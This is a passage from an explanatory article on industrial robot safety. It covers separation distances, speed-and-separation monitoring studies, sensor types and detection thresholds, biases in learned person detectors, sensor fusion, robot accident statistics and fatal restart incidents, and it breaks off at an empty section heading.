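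They then replayed the recorded paths against each field that would fit the cell and counted the stops it would have caused. Every field was tested on the same paths, so a busy shift could not make one look worse than another. The program recommended the field with the lowest total cost, and a safety engineer decided whether to adopt it.

In both cells, people spent most of their time in a small area in front of the workpiece holder and rarely entered large parts of the field. Bajrami and colleagues give dimensions for only one cell. There, the program proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, which still met the separation requirement. Output rose by an average of 9% across the two cells during the test.

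The gain is useful, but it comes from two cells whose detailed data are confidential, and Bajrami and colleagues call the figures indicative. They measured output, not whether the risk of injury changed. They argue that the system is safe because the camera never controls the robot. If the software miscounts people, its recommendation gets worse, but the scanner still stops the arm, and the field still has to satisfy the formula.

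I find nothing wrong with this argument as long as the camera records are used only to choose among fields that satisfy the formula.

The film records would be a poor reason to set the stopping distance below the minimum. If nobody entered a corner during a week of filming, visits to that corner are rare, but they are no less dangerous when they happen.

Despite the gain, Bajrami and colleagues could not find a third test customer, and even the first two took a lot of persuading. Companies worried about data protection. They were also reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

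A 2025 survey of German system integrators by Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus, the last of whom also worked on the camera study, found similar attitudes. As Bajrami and colleagues report it, 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often (45.8%). Risk assessment accounted for 43.8% of the problems they reported in deploying these robots. Most respondents (66%) thought safety data would help them with it, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. The respondents' firms sell robot cells and would gain from looser limits, so the survey is better evidence that integrators are frustrated than that the standard is too cautious.

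Bajrami and colleagues conclude that their method would work best before a cell goes into service, when there is no accepted design to disturb. But a cell has no traffic to film at that stage, and they found that traffic differed noticeably between cells of similar size and equipment. A planner would have to guess the traffic, or film the site before the robot is installed and hope that people walk the same way afterwards.

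### Zones that move with the arm

A fixed field is set for the worst case for both the arm and the person, so it stops the arm even when the arm is at the far end of its reach or moving away. Pupa and colleagues call the usual practice overly conservative because a robot moving away from somebody needs no speed limit to protect them.

Svarny and colleagues compared fixed zones with distances measured from the robot's moving parts. They had an arm repeat a simple task while somebody reached in to replace an object, and they tracked the person with a depth camera and software that locates a person's joints. They had to add the robot's 0.8 m reach to the 1.17 m when they measured from its base, but not when they measured from the moving parts. They also tried slowing the arm to 0.42 m/s first and stopping it only if the person came closer. Of the set-ups that responded to the person's distance,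 the two that measured from the moving parts and also slowed the arm before stopping it finished the task fastest.

Slowing first would help the box-stacking cell too. The arm could drop to half speed when someone came within about 2.0 m and stop when they came within 0.97 m. The outer circle is larger than the original field, so more people would affect the arm, but most would only slow it for a few seconds, and nobody would have to press reset.

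Changing the zone continuously can save more time. Scalera and colleagues, in a 2022 paper that Bajrami and colleagues cite, recalculated the zones while the arm moved and planned the quickest stop its motors allowed. They reported that tasks took up to 60.8% less time than with a fixed application of ISO/TS 15066, and up to 26.5% less than with a comparable moving-zone method. Bajrami and colleagues note that researchers usually test such methods in simulation or on a single laboratory arm, with the person's position already known. This may be why their own gain in working factories was only 9%.

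The robot also loses time because the standard rule assumes that everyone is always walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. If the worker in the box-stacking cell stood still, the arm would need only 0.73 m, but the controller can't justify using that shorter distance when its scanner only detects that an object is there. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constant speed with a prediction based on the person's measured speed and acceleration. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, using recordings of real human movement, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed under the standard rule and completed 41 laps of its task. With the prediction and freedom to swerve, it completed 994.

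The two methods differ both in the walking speed they assume and in how far they let the arm leave its path, so this comparison does not show how much of the delay came from the walking-speed assumption. The standard rule kept the arm on its path, while the faster method let it stray a long way, and a swerving arm can hit fixed machinery or confuse the person it is avoiding. A second version of the faster method kept the arm close to its path and cut the average deviation by 63%. Both versions depend on the person carrying on roughly as predicted while the arm brakes. The prediction is updated 500 times a second, but if the person suddenly turns round, an arm that needs half a second to stop will keep moving for that long.

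### What the motor factory measured

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how much different stop rules disrupted a real production line. They work for Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, and installed a two-armed robot in the company's own factory to solder cables onto electric motors. The robot had no fence, and workers approached it every 12 to 15 minutes to bring parts and collect finished motors.

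A laser sensor scanned the workstation in three dimensions. Ten times a second, a neural network (a program trained on examples) estimated which parts of the space around the robot contained something that was not part of the robot. The robot stopped if the network detected anything in the inner zone, and slowed to 70% of its normal speed if the network detected something only in the outer zone.

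To compare three rules, Kim and colleagues recorded the sensor data and the robot's movements while it made ten motors with workers present. They then replayed the recording under each rule and calculated how much longer the work would have taken than with a robot that never slowed or stopped for anyone.

| Rule | Added production time |
|---|---|
| Stop if the sensor registers anything within 0.2 m of the table | 23% |
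| Learned monitor with fixed stop and slow-down zones | 9% |
| Learned monitor with stop zones that move with the arm | 11% |

Under the third rule, each part of the arm had an imaginary sphere around it, with a radius set by the separation formula, so the sphere grew when that part sped up and shrank when it slowed. This did no better than fixed zones, which is a little surprising, but the robot worked in a small space, where a fixed zone wastes little. Ten motors also take only about 26 minutes to make, so the difference between 9% and 11% is roughly half a minute. Both figures are about three minutes or more below 23%, which is better evidence that the simple distance rule was wasteful on this line.

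The replay measured only lost time. Kim and colleagues did not report how often each rule would have failed to stop for a person in danger, so we can't tell from the figures whether the learned monitor avoided only false stops or some necessary ones too. A monitor that never detected anyone would have scored 0% lost time. The researchers describe their monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system, and its detection errors would need a separate test. People's movements in a replay also stay the same whatever the robot does, but someone who sees a real robot stop may well step closer.

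The moving zones also depend on an optimistic stopping time. Kim and colleagues cautiously assumed that people approach at 2 m/s rather than the usual 1.6 m/s, but they also assumed that the robot stops in 0.01 s, compared with 0.43 s for Svarny and colleagues' arm. If stopping took 0.1 s, the person's movement alone would add 18 cm to the required distance.

### Running, falling and reaching in

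The formula assumes that the person and the arm are heading straight for each other, but it does not cover running, jumping or falling. ISO excludes these movements from ISO 13855, and ANSI's summary of *ISO 13855:2010* shows that the edition cited by the robot standard excludes them too. ISO defends its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but notes that other kinds of approach may be faster or slower. It also limits the standard to protecting people aged 14 and over.

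Suppose somebody jogs into the box-stacking cell at 3 m/s, perhaps to catch a falling box. The jogger meets the arm 0.3 s after crossing the edge of the field, when the arm has been braking for only 0.1 s and is still moving at 1.0 m/s. If the moving metal and cargo weigh 200 kg, they carry 100 joules at impact, even though every component has worked as designed. To protect the jogger, the field would have to extend to 2.23 m. It would then cover more than twice the area, and the robot would stop more often.

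A person who falls can reach the arm before the scanner detects them. Someone standing 1.6 m from the arm is just outside the scanner's field. If they trip and fall forward with their arms out, their hands can be about 1.8 m ahead of their feet while still a metre above the floor, and no part of their body will have crossed the plane that the scanner sweeps.

Reaching in is more common, and the standards provide for it. ISO requires the designer to consider whether somebody could reach over, through, around or under a safeguard, and to use the largest distance that results. At the light curtain, the hand interrupts the beams, so the main change is its higher speed. Using 2.0 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s in the cell's formula adds 0.20 m. At the scanner, a worker can lean in over the scanning plane with a hand perhaps 0.8 m ahead of the shins, which makes the cell's allowance of 0.2 m far too small.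 An allowance of 0.8 m would increase the distance to 2.13 m.

Spare distance gives some protection against all of this, which is a reason to be careful about trimming a field that looks too large. If the 0.31 m that the Stuttgart program proposed to remove was spare, keeping it in a cell that takes half a second to stop would have protected somebody moving at up to 2.2 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s. Slowing the arm without shrinking the field also adds spare distance. At half speed, the box-stacking arm would stop in time for somebody entering its original field at up to 3.2 m/s, so it would stop before the jogger reached it.

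## What to sense and where to set the threshold

The separation formula assumes that the scanner registers a person as soon as they cross the edge of the field. But a safety sensor measures only a physical quantity, such as the light reaching it or the weight on the floor, and a rule specifies which readings count as a person. Whether the box-stacking cell protects somebody therefore depends on which quantity the engineer measures and how strong a reading must be to stop the arm.

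### What the sensors measure

The table covers the sensors engineers use most, along with two newer kinds, 3D cameras and learned person detectors. Swarf is the metal chips a cutting tool throws off.

| Sensor | What it measures | Whom it can miss | What can cause a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Whether each infrared beam reaches its receiver | Anyone already past the curtain, or who went over or round it | Flying swarf, thick dust, plastic wrap, a post knocked out of line |
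| Laser scanner | How long a pulse of light takes to return from the nearest object in a flat plane | Anyone above or below the plane, or behind an object | Dust, steam, strong sunlight, a stray box |
| Pressure mat | Weight on the floor | Anyone who steps over the mat or stands on machinery | A dropped box, a trolley, a damaged contact |
| Radar | Distance and speed of whatever reflects radio waves | Anyone behind metal or keeping very still | Fans, moving machine parts, vibrating sheet metal |
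| 3D camera | Distance to each point in view | Anyone behind an object, or in very dark or shiny clothing | Dust, glare, the arm itself |
| Learned person detector | How closely an image or 3D scan resembles examples of people | Anyone whose posture, clothing or lighting was rare in the examples | A coat on a hook, a poster, a reflection |

A light curtain detects a worker crossing it but not one already inside the guarded area, because the beams are clear again once the worker has walked through. Polished metal beside the curtain can also reflect light around a hand and into the receiver, so the beam never appears to break.

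A pressure mat detects a person equally well whether they are moving or standing still, and whatever they are wearing. But it covers only the floor, and in the box-stacking cell the pallets would keep it triggered all day.

Radar works through dust, smoke and plastic film, which block light. Many radars distinguish people from their surroundings by movement, so they may miss a worker who stands still. A radar sensitive enough to detect breathing, which moves the chest by a few millimetres, can find that worker but may also react to a vibrating panel.

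Dark cloth reflects little of a scanner's light, and a polished surface may reflect it away from the scanner. Makers of safety scanners allow for dark cloth by testing with objects that reflect only about 2% of the light. Ordinary 3D cameras may be less reliable on such surfaces. In the motor factory, Kim and colleagues got noisy depth readings from thin or reflective parts such as cables and solder pads.

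### A worked example of a threshold

Suppose that a sensor gives every object a score, and that the robot stops if the score is above a threshold t. Clutter, meaning everything that isn't a person, scores 0 on average, and people score 3. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie within 1 of their average. Then

share of clutter that stops the robot = 1 − Φ(t)

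share of people missed = Φ(t − 3)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table assumes ten approaches by people and sixty pieces of clutter an hour.

| Threshold | Clutter that stops the robot | People missed | False stops an hour | Average time between missed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 0.6 | 24 minutes |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 4 | 1.5 hours |
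| 0 | 50% | 0.13% | 30 | 74 hours |
| −2.2 | 98.6% | 0.00001% | 59 | 1 million hours |

The last row starts from a target of one missed person per million hours. A million hours contain ten million approaches, so the sensor may miss only one person in 10⁷. One part in 10⁷ of a bell curve's area lies more than 5.2 standard deviations below the average, which puts the threshold at 3 − 5.2 = −2.2. The robot then stops for about 99% of clutter, which is almost the same as counting every object as a person without using a score.

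To hold false alarms to 1% as well, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the clutter average and 5.20 below the average for people. The two averages must therefore be about 7.5 standard deviations apart instead of 3. Moving the threshold changes neither average, so the engineer needs a better sensor or a less cluttered floor.

The best threshold for a given sensor depends on how bad each error is. If N_c pieces of clutter and N_p people come by in an hour, and a false stop costs c_f and a missed person c_m, the total cost is lowest at

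t = 1.5 + ⅓ ln(N_c·c_f / N_p·c_m)

With six times as much clutter as people, a threshold of 1.5 is right only if missing a person is six times as bad as a false stop. A threshold of −2.2 is right if missing a person is about 400,000 times as bad. If a false stop wastes a minute, that makes a missed person as bad as losing roughly 6,700 hours, or more than three years of one person's working time. A death is far worse than that, but most missed detections hurt nobody, so how bad a miss is on average depends on how often one ends in an injury, which can't be determined from the scores.

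### Where the example is too simple

The example counts every missed approach as a dangerous failure, although the arm is often somewhere else. It also relies on the shape of the bell curve more than five standard deviations from the average, where hardly anyone has data. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold would have to drop to −4.8, and practically all clutter would be mistaken for a person.

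A real scanner also sweeps the floor many times a second, so it has several chances to detect each person. If the sweeps were independent, a sensor that misses 6.7% of people in one sweep would miss only 0.45% in two. But a cause of misses such as black trousers is still there in the next sweep, so repetition helps much less than that. If any one sweep can stop the robot, more sweeps also make it more likely that clutter will stop it.

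The most doubtful assumption is that people are all alike. The better sensor has averages 7.5 apart and a threshold of 2.33. If one person in a thousand is crouching and scores only 3 on average, the sensor misses a quarter of the crouching people. Those misses alone amount to one person every 400 hours, against a target of one every million hours. The average score for people hardly changes, so an engineer who checked only the average would not notice the problem.

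### Performance levels

Manufacturers do quote figures of less than one in a million, but these are for a safety function's average chance of a dangerous failure per hour. That chance largely determines the function's *performance level*, a reliability grade from a to e. Level a allows up to 10⁻⁴, level c up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ and level e less than 10⁻⁷. According to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026), robots that share a space with people commonly need level d, which runs from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁶, a cell that runs 4,000 hours a year would average one dangerous failure every 250 years, and a thousand such cells would average four a year.

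The limit applies to the whole safety function, so the chances for its parts are added together. If the scanner, the controller and the robot's stopping circuit each have a chance of 4 × 10⁻⁷, each part is within level d, but the total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is level c.

*The dual aspects of robot safety* (Brandt, 2023), an article on the blog of the robot maker Universal Robots, distinguishes sensitivity, the force it takes to make an arm stop, from reliability, the likelihood that the stopping function works when needed. The same distinction applies to a scanner. Its failure figure covers faults, such as a dead receiver or a relay stuck closed, that prevent it from working as designed. A scanner that misses a worker standing on the conveyor above its scanning plane has no fault, so even daily misses over ten years would not affect its level d rating.

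Other standards, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), deal with what a sensor can detect. The IEC 61496 series covers particular products, including light curtains and laser scanners, and specifies test objects that they must detect. IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) is a general specification for sensors that the series does not fully cover. It defines indoor and outdoor conditions that can impair detection, and tests for them. A later part, IEC TS 62998-3 (2023), gives guidance on the materials that a sensor must be able to detect and on interference from nearby objects. These documents cover much of what the performance level leaves out. But a scanner that detects every test cylinder on the floor still can't detect a person above its scanning plane, so the engineer who installs it has to deal with that.

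### Putting a failure rate on detection

Thumm and colleagues tried to include detection errors in the hourly figure. Their software estimates the positions of a person's joints from camera images and predicts where they will be over the next 0.4 s. It draws a sphere around each predicted position, large enough to have contained the joint 99.99% of the time in recordings set aside for calibration. The arm may continue only if it can stop without entering any space the person might reach.

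They ran the software on further recordings and collected 436 predictions in which a joint ended up outside its sphere. They placed these failed predictions at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times and found four contacts that the system would have allowed. This gave an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, just within level d, for a setting where a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour.

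They also tested more and less cautious versions. The volume in the table is the space that the system reserves for the person.

| How the system predicts where the person may be | Median volume | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres without calibration | 0.011 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |
| Spheres calibrated for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Spheres calibrated for the whole movement at once | 0.413 m³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
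| Standard assumption of up to 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Among the three versions with spheres, those that reserved more space had fewer failures, as in the threshold example. Calibration made a very large difference. Without it, the bound is one dangerous failure every 62 hours.

The evidence is weaker than the billions of placements make it look, because they all reuse the same 436 failures and all the test recordings are of one person. Thumm and colleagues left out movements faster than 2 m/s, and their method assumes that exactly one person is in view. They describe their result as "necessary but not sufficient" for level d, which also requires protection against software faults and against a single cause that disables several parts at once. Their system has one channel and no spare hardware.

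### Whom learned detectors miss

A learned person detector is meant to move the scores of people and clutter further apart. In *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, Lee, Jheng and colleagues (2023) mounted a camera above a KUKA arm in a grinding cell and trained a small neural network to find people. The network recognised them 97% of the time, and the arm stopped within about 50 ms when someone entered the danger zone. But if 3% of approaches went undetected, the detector would miss someone every three hours and twenty minutes on average in a cell with ten approaches an hour.

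Newer tests show that detectors are more likely to miss people who are kneeling or bending than people who are standing. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes by computer and changed only the workers' posture. Their detector found 54.6% of 968 standing workers, and about 17 percentage points fewer when the same figures were in poses such as kneeling and bending. Since a crouching person also takes up less of the picture, they repeated the test on 130 people with the heights matched. Among these people, the gap was 29 points before matching, 18 when they shrank the standing figures and 25 when they enlarged the posed ones.

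The absolute figures are a poor guide to how well the detector would work in a factory. Its final training used only 200 photographs, and swapping one set of computer-generated bodies for another changed the result as much as posture did. The comparison between postures is more reliable because the bodies and scenes stayed the same.

Collecting more footage may not fix this. Kneeling and bending workers made up only about 2% of Agarwal and colleagues' image library, and an automatic quality filter seems to be part of the reason. By four different checks, the filter kept such poses only 26% to 66% as often as other poses. It tends to discard pictures of unusual postures that are hard for the software to analyse, so a detector trained on the remaining pictures has fewer examples of those postures to learn from.

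Moving the sensor can cause a similar problem. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) hung a LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance in three dimensions, from an industrial crane. They tried detectors trained on data from cars, whose sensors scan people from the side. Only two detectors found anybody: one found 43% of the people within 5 m and the other 52%. After retraining on 29 labelled scans from the crane, they found 73% and 85%. The one that did better at close range found 98% of people within 2 m. These are large gains for little work, but the test set had only 76 scans of ten people.

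Objects that hide part of a scene cause both missed hazards and false alarms. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) describes a video system that found 85.2% of the clips that human annotators marked as unsafe. It missed some because the crane's hook was out of view. It also raised false alarms when a worker and a load overlapped in the image but were at different depths.

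Protective clothing can make a person harder to detect. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports tests in which three cars drove at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road. When the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs, much like those on a road worker's outfit, two of the cars, a Honda and a Mazda, did not slow under any of the lighting levels. When it wore plain black and the crossing was lit to the recommended level, the Honda cut its speed by 39% and the Mazda by 84%. More light did not always help. When the dummy wore white, the Honda cut its speed by 95% in moderate light but only 62% in brighter light.

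These were road vehicles, and a factory sensor may behave differently. The Subaru avoided the dummy in every run but one, so reflective strips don't always prevent detection. But if workers wear reflective strips, the engineer should test whether the sensor detects a person wearing them.

Poor visibility has equally uneven effects. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that the accuracy of several current detectors fell steadily as images got worse. A rule that stops the robot when the picture loses too much contrast would not reliably protect people from this. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors for aerial search and rescue, compared simulated smoke and dust that left almost the same contrast. A detector found 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust. A contrast limit adequate for smoke would have let the robot run in dust with nearly everyone undetected.

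### Specifying "person"

A tester can try only the postures and clothes that somebody has thought of, so a definition of a person would help. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the safety standard for car electronics, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) asked how to specify what counts as a pedestrian. They cited evidence that rules can specify such a category only partly, and that examples have to supply the rest.

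A partial rule can still be useful. If no pedestrian is more than 9 feet tall, a system can reject anything taller as a false alarm. But the rule can't reject a pallet leg, which is well under 9 feet, and it could wrongly reject a worker if the detector treated the worker and a ladder as one tall object. Another rule might count anything with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs as a person. That rule would miss a worker whose head is inside a machine, and somebody would still have to define a head and an arm.

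*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposed specifying the conditions instead. The specification lists the poses, movements and activities to detect, and anything that might make detection harder, such as lighting, clothing and objects in the way. It sets a detection range, a time limit and a bound on uncertainty for each situation. For the box-stacking cell, one line might require the sensor to detect a crouching worker in dark trousers, half hidden by a pallet, at 2 m within 0.1 s.

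Such a list is only as good as its entries. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's automatic brake, used eight simulated pedestrians, including a child, a male construction worker and men and women in casual and business dress. Each appeared in 616 scenarios, 4,928 in all, and always moved in a straight line at a constant speed. Passing them all would not show whether the brake works for someone who stops to tie a shoelace. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) looked for missing entries more systematically. They collected attributes that often go with the word "pedestrian", such as a wheelchair, and added matching pictures to the training data. This method finds common attributes more easily than rare ones.

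In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used human performance as the standard instead of a definition. They showed about 2,000 participants pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car in them. Some pictures were clear, and others had one of eight changes, such as frost, blur or altered brightness. A score from 0 to 1 measured how much each change degraded the picture. They used the answers to find how far a picture could degrade before people did worse, which for frost was 0.84. They require a vision system to be as accurate on all pictures up to that point as it is on clear ones.

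None of the 13 image-recognition models they checked met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close; one model's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1% when they added visual noise. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) later found that the gap between people and neural networks was bigger than earlier tests had detected, especially for blurred pictures.

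A machine can check this requirement, which makes it better than "detect all people". But it only compares a system with itself, so a detector that misses kneeling workers in clear pictures could still pass if it misses them equally often in frosty ones. Human sight may also be too low a standard where a sensor can do better. In thick dust, for example, radar can detect a worker a few metres away whom nobody can see.

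The monitor in the motor factory reacts to anything that isn't part of the robot, so it doesn't need a definition of a person. A person's posture and clothing should affect detection less, but a stray box will again stop the robot.

### Combining sensors

If one sensor misses some people, an engineer can add another and stop the robot when either detects something. If each sensor misses 1% of people and their errors are independent, both miss the same person only once in 10,000 approaches, but false stops roughly double. The engineer could instead stop the robot only when both detect something. This would nearly eliminate false stops, but the robot would fail to stop for almost 2% of people, about twice as many as with one sensor.

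Errors are seldom independent, because whatever hides a person from one sensor may hide them from the other. If each sensor misses a share p of people, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If each sensor misses 1% of people and their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, both sensors miss 0.11% of people, eleven times as many as if the errors were independent. Adding the second sensor then cuts misses by a factor of nine instead of a hundred.

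Averaging the sensors' scores runs into the same limit. In the threshold example, the averages for people and clutter were 3 standard deviations apart, and the cell needed 7.5. If n sensors of this kind have scores with a correlation of ρ, averaging them gives a separation of

3·√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Seven independent sensors would be enough. If the correlation between sensors, ρ, is 0.1, sixteen are needed. If ρ is above about 0.16, no number of sensors is enough, because the separation can never exceed 3/√ρ.

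How a second sensor detects people matters more than how many sensors there are. Two identical scanners side by side will both fail to detect a worker behind a pallet. Placing one on the far side of the cell helps with this problem, but not with dust. Radar is less affected by dust, but a steel cabinet can block both radar and light. iTeh's *WG 14*, a catalogue page for the committee behind IEC TS 62998, lists a companion report with examples of how to combine safety sensors into one system.

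*HitoMi-Cam* (2025) compares two ways of detecting people that fail in different situations. One detects human shapes, and the other identifies clothing by how the fabric reflects different wavelengths of light, including infrared. In a simulated search for disaster victims, the shape-based detector failed when the target lay in an unusual shape, but the fabric-based one still found it. However, the targets were pieces of clothing with nobody in them, so in a factory the fabric-based method would stop the robot for a jacket on a hook.

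For the box-stacking cell, the engineer might start with the people the existing scanner is known to miss, such as someone standing on the conveyor or leaning in over the scanning plane. A second scanner at shin height would miss them too. An overhead 3D camera or radar could detect them, although the arm would sometimes block its view, and the controller would need to tell the moving arm from a person.

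## Restart, maintenance and bypassing: when the rules are switched off

A sensor protects people only while it can stop the arm. When a box jams or a scanner needs adjusting, someone has to go past the gate and the light curtain to work next to the robot. Engineers write exceptions to the safety rules for this work. Workers also *bypass* safeguards, which means disabling them or getting round them in ways their designers did not intend.

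### What people are doing when robots injure them

In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) used government statistics and investigation reports to compile 369 accidents in which robots injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. They classified the accidents in several ways.

| Sorted by | Main groups |
|---|---|
| What happened | Caught or crushed 191, struck 134, fell 13, hit by a flying object 12 |
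| Task | Operation 46%, maintenance 43%, installation or preparation 11% |
| Direct cause | Unsafe behaviour 237, unsafe conditions 132 |

Most of the "operation" accidents happened during abnormal jobs rather than normal running with everybody outside. Typical jobs were pulling something out of a machine without stopping it properly, or checking whether the products were in order. Maintenance and installation, which usually take people inside, alone make up 54% of all the accidents. The figures don't show how often a safeguard was off at the time.

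Maintenance also takes far less time than production. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it accounts for a tenth of the hours people spend near robots. Since 43% of the accidents happen during maintenance, an hour of it would be about seven times as dangerous as an hour of anything else.

The split between unsafe behaviour and unsafe conditions is less useful. "Troubleshooting" counts as a condition and "access to dangerous places or parts" as behaviour, but a worker troubleshooting a robot often has to get close to dangerous parts. Access accounts for 148 of the 237 accidents blamed on behaviour, yet Lee, Shin and Lim themselves trace it to haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines. They also examined three risk assessments from Korean electronics manufacturers, which listed 70 hazards in total, and found that none dealt with workers' psychology or job stress.

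*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identifies 41 deaths, 34 of them involving stationary robots. Layne, of the federal workplace safety research institute NIOSH, searched the descriptions in a national census of deaths at work for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 cases (59%). Seventeen of those 24 specify the kind of maintenance, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

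The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. The rise may only reflect better descriptions, since the census allowed much longer ones from 2011. Layne treats such shares as minimums and thinks the search missed some deaths. An earlier NIOSH count, reported by EHS Today, found at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found, in a period two years shorter. Much of the difference probably comes from what was counted as a robot.

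*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the serious-injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The paper's recommendations include guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, since a scanner sweeping the floor at shin height can't detect a hand.

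Keyword searches also pick up accidents that have little to do with robots. The twenty latest entries for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, which run to February 2024, include nine deaths, one of them from natural causes, and a finger lost while removing a tyre from a rim. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, about a fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar strains, which no stopping rule could prevent.

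### Three deaths that the rules allowed

On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan was giving trouble, so somebody asked Robert Williams, aged 25, to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). The robot kept working, and nobody found Williams for another half hour. Layne counts his as the first robot-related death in the United States.

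The rack had no safeguard that stopped the system when a person was inside. Williams was there because the system had stopped doing its job properly, and people go where the design assumes they won't when such faults occur. A designer might see little need for such a safeguard because the system normally fetches parts automatically.

The second death happened on 29 March 2018. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which draws on an OSHA record, a 63-year-old employee entered a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment and stayed to see whether the problem was fixed. After two cycles without incident, the employee stepped into one robot's section of the cell during the third. The arm came down and pushed the employee's head onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in place, and a probe on the jig pierced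 the skull.

A restart rule usually relies on a person to confirm that the cell is empty. Here the operator had been told to restart the robot so that somebody inside the cell could watch. A better view would not have helped, because the job seemed to require a person and a moving robot in the same place.

The third death was at a food plant in Goseong, the same South Korean county where a robot killed a man in 2023. The plant belongs to Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. According to 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, a report for the news site iNews24, a contractor's employee in his forties was there on 21 September 2026 during a test of stacking export goods on pallets. Staff stopped the robotic equipment, dealt with a problem and told the workers to leave. Staff then restarted it without noticing that the man was still inside, tidying products on a pallet, and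 the machine crushed his upper body. He died four days later.

The police and the labour ministry were still investigating a week after the accident, and the news report does not describe the plant's sensors or reset controls. But telling people to leave does not confirm that they have all left, and nothing prevented the restart while one person was still there.

### Why a sensor at the entrance loses track of people

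Suppose a worker enters the box-stacking cell through the gate and a colleague shuts it behind them. The gate switch now gives the same signal as when the cell is empty, and so does the light curtain once the worker has passed through it. Because the readings are the same, no rule based only on the current state of these two sensors can forbid a restart when someone is inside and permit it when the cell is empty.

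The controller therefore needs a *restart interlock*, which stores the fact that a safeguard has triggered and keeps the robot stopped until somebody presses reset, even if every sensor has gone back to normal. It would probably have saved the worker who cleaned a sensor's reflector and was struck when the restored beam let the robot resume. *Electro-sensitive protective devices*, guidance from the sensor maker Leuze, requires the safety function to include a restart interlock if somebody can step behind a light curtain undetected.

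The interlock records only that somebody may have gone in, not whether they have come out, so a person has to supply that information.

A robot can be set to run only when the number of people who have entered its cell minus the number who have left is zero, but any miscount stays in the total. If two workers walk in close together and the counter registers one, the count drops to zero when the first leaves, with the second still inside. If 80 people go in and out each shift, making 160 crossings, and the counter gets one crossing in a thousand wrong, there will be an error about every six shifts. Some errors will leave the count too high, and the robot won't start, even with the cell empty, until somebody corrects the figure by hand. After a few of those, the staff may correct it without searching the cell.

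### Pressing reset

The usual restart rule puts the reset button outside the cell, where the person pressing it can see the whole danger zone and nobody inside can reach it. That person is in effect a sensor, and often a very good one, since people can recognise a crouching colleague. But in the box-stacking cell, a stack of boxes as tall as a person hides any worker behind it. The person at the button may also have arrived too late to see the worker go in.

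False stops make this check less reliable. With the threshold at 0 in the earlier example, clutter stops the robot 30 times an hour, so somebody presses reset 240 times in an eight-hour shift when no one is inside. By the end of the shift, they are unlikely to still be looking carefully behind the boxes. A cautious sensor setting can therefore make the restart rule less effective.

Some cells have a second button deep inside. A worker must walk in, press it, then come out and press the outer button within perhaps 20 seconds. The worker therefore has to walk past the places that can't be seen from outside. This adds half a minute or more to every stop, and a second worker can still enter unnoticed after the first has passed.

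### Sensing people inside the cell

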